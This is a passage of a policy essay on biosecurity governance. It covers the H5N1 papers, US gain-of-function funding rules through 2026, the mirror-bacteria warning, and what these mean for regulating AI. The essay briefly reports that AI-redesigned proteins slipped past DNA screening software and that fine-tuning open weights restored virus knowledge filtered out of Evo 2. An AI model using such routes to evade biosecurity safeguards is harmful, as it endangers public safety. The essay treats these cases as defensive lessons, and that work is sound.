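In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. NSABB then examined revised versions of both papers and, in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Berns considered the failure of redaction an important reason for the reversal, but the board had also come to think the research was less dangerous than it first appeared. *Nature*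 published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Redaction came too late to control much of the information. Fouchier had already announced his main finding, so other skilled groups knew that it was possible (an idea hazard), and editors and reviewers had seen the full manuscripts. Flu researchers had more success in stopping their own experiments. In January 2012 about 40 of them announced a 60-day moratorium, which eventually lasted a year, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*

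### From a funding pause to a funding ban

The government then focused on which experiments to fund. In October 2014 it paused funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities.) NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review of individual projects.

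Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that "a whole bunch of things got published" as soon as the pause ended, as if work had continued in the background. This is her impression, and she doesn't give a count. Some of the papers could have come from exempt projects or from groups with other funding. A funding pause can still delay publications without stopping all the research behind them.

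In 2024 the US government combined its rules for dual-use biology and enhanced pathogens into one policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federal funding for work that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function research. The office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that there was no practical reason for the delay.

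The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home or abroad, and for life sciences research in countries the government considers a threat. A project that only might become dangerous can still get money after a review:

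1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the project could fall under the policy.
2. A panel of at least five people at the scientist's institution, none with a conflict of interest, assesses the risks and benefits and helps write a safety plan.
3. A single independent federal body reviews the case, normally within 90 days, and advises the agency that would pay for it.

If a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The federal body may also audit up to 25% of declarations that a project is harmless.

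Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the older rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on what the research could cause. Scientists can easily check a list, but it won't include an organism nobody has made yet. A rule based on consequences covers new organisms but leaves more room for disagreement. Legislators writing AI rules face the same choice, as in the dispute over SB 1047's size threshold.

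The policy has little to do with finished papers, beyond suggesting that journals consider stricter review for risky manuscripts. But the harms that reviewers may consider include information hazards, so the danger of publishing a result can count against a project before it begins.

The U.S. government gave agencies and institutions until mid-January 2027 to put most of this into practice. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the agencies issue their guidance and set up the reviews. Healthcare Purchasing News reports in *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* that microbiologists have warned the restrictions could weaken the country's response to outbreaks. People who want a complete ban object that a laboratory with no federal funding can still do the prohibited work. According to the policy, stopping this would require a new law.

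### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. Nobody can make such an organism yet, and most experts think it is at least ten years away.

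In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria without strong new evidence that they were safe. Several of them had once hoped to create such bacteria, according to JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from “mirror bacteria”* (2024). In 2019, the US National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million in grants for work towards mirror cells, the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports. Kate Adamala, a biochemist who had shared in that funding, helped write the warning.

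Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that somebody in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, the alignment community's largest funder, suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biosecurity risks, including those from mirror life. Scientists first discussed the danger in small private meetings. A few weeks before publication, they briefed a wider group of synthetic biologists in confidence.

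The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria gave two reasons for publishing in their technical report. First, without a warning, well-meaning researchers would probably create the bacteria eventually and could cause irreversible harm by accident. Second, creating them within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, so the warning would give little help to anyone who wanted to cause harm soon. It could also persuade scientists and funders not to develop the tools that would make the work easier. However, George Church of Harvard has said that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. If he is right, drawing attention to the danger was riskier than the scientists thought.

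The warning seems to have worked so far. Two of its authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life. UNESCO has recommended a global moratorium, and the July 2026 US policy treats the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. But this case was easier than most because few people were working towards mirror bacteria, no company depended on them, and scientists could keep studying individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs and can't reproduce.

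Scientists find it harder to agree on where useful research ends. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China is trying to build a mirror version of one cell component, which could speed up drug discovery. John Glass, who co-wrote the warning, told Zadeh that success would bring mirror life much closer. Zhu has argued against hasty bans.

Others doubt that mirror bacteria pose much danger. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas expects them to compete badly with natural bacteria, and worries that restricting research so early could prevent valuable discoveries. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, thinks the subject distracts from threats that already exist. Outside scrutiny is especially useful because much of the follow-up depends on one network of funders. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, helps pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked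 the National Academies to hold a workshop on the risks.

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* rejects secrecy as a way to prevent mirror life. Scientists around the world have the relevant skills and materials, and a secret programme could make rival governments suspect each other of building a weapon.

### Secrecy in biosecurity

Biosecurity researchers close to the alignment community rarely describe catastrophic threats in public, though mirror life is an exception. They usually avoid writing down how an attack might work, and often share details only in private conversations. This caution is more reasonable than it would be in computer security, because developing a vaccine and getting it to everyone takes much longer than patching software.

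A member of this community has argued that so much caution leads to poor thinking. Senior people disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and newcomers can't learn the rules because explaining them might reveal the secrets. Newcomers therefore defer to a few experts, many of them at the main funder, who don't have time to explain their reasoning. Some then concentrate on a short list of approved ideas, such as better protective equipment and germ-killing ultraviolet light. The critic of secrecy in alignment research had also complained that secret ideas get no feedback.

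Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each. They last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost around $8 billion a year, excluding storage. A government would reasonably want to know which threats justify that expense and whether the respirators would stop them. Advocates who refuse to discuss this are asking officials to trust them. One professor sympathetic to the community said he couldn't see how it expected to solve a problem it couldn't discuss.

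The critic suggested a written guide to what is safe to share, a trusted person whom newcomers could ask, and a private forum with vetted members. These would help people inside the field more than officials outside it. A grantmaker in biosecurity replied that much of the silence comes from the time it takes to write things up and from organisations' worries about their reputations and upsetting donors, rather than from dangerous information. Researchers could discuss strategy more openly without revealing any threats. The mirror-life warning has also given them a worst case they can discuss in public.

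### Biological AI models

Biological AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and they can propose new sequences. The White House's 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use a model to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a foreign country or organisation on the government's list of concerns. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) emphasises that the White House science office will convene a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology.

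This is a sensible boundary if the laboratory work is the hard part. It becomes less reliable as models get better and laboratory work gets easier, and it leaves developers to decide what to publish. Some of them leave dangerous data out of training. When the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released its genome model Evo 2 in February 2025, it excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The model performed poorly on those viruses. But Arc published the weights, so others could train the model further, and researchers found later that year that doing so could restore some of the missing ability.

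In 2025 experiments, also in biology, researchers filtered dangerous information out of language models' training data. The effect lasted through a good deal of retraining, but the models could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering therefore works best when other people also keep that information from circulating.

People who test models for dangerous knowledge have to decide how much of the test to reveal. The Virology Capabilities Test, introduced in 2025, has public scores, but access to its questions is restricted. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. The scores show that models know a lot of practical virology, but most readers can't check how closely the questions relate to real misuse.

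Another project succeeded at the selective sharing that had failed with H5N1. Researchers led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software sometimes missed them. They warned suppliers privately and helped improve the software, though it still missed a few designs, and published the finding in *Science* in October 2025. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, had agreed to hold the sensitive data and vet anyone who asked for it. This worked where the NSABB's attempt had failed partly because the team had arranged, before publishing, for someone to handle requests.

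### How AI differs

The US government funds much of the country's biology research, so it can impose rules as a condition of funding, without passing a law. Those rules are weakest for privately funded research, and nearly all frontier AI development is privately funded, by investors and customers. Coefficient Giving could require the safety researchers it supports to have their papers reviewed before publication, but the companies that build the models would still be free to publish without review.

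**Institutional review.** Biologists can often describe in advance what an experiment is supposed to change, so reviewers have something to assess. AI developers may not know what a larger model can do until they have trained it. A review before training can still check security and testing plans, but developers also need to keep checking during the work. The rule that a scientist must stop and report within 24 hours would work well for AI too, if developers notice the problem, which OpenAI at first failed to do in the Hugging Face attack.

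Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, and both systems follow the Asilomar principle that greater risk calls for stronger precautions. Cutting a model off from outside networks resembles sealing a laboratory, and removing its hacking skills resembles using a weakened host organism. But an isolated AI agent loses much of its value to customers, whereas bacteria can be useful to science without leaving the building.

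Recombinant DNA was a small field in 1974, and 11 respected members could persuade the rest to wait. The few companies that train frontier models might be able to agree too, but they compete for far larger rewards, and many more people can modify a model when its weights are open. Mirror-life researchers could give up making mirror organisms and still make the useful molecules. AI developers cannot separate the danger from the benefit as cleanly, because customers pay for the same general abilities that make a frontier model dangerous.
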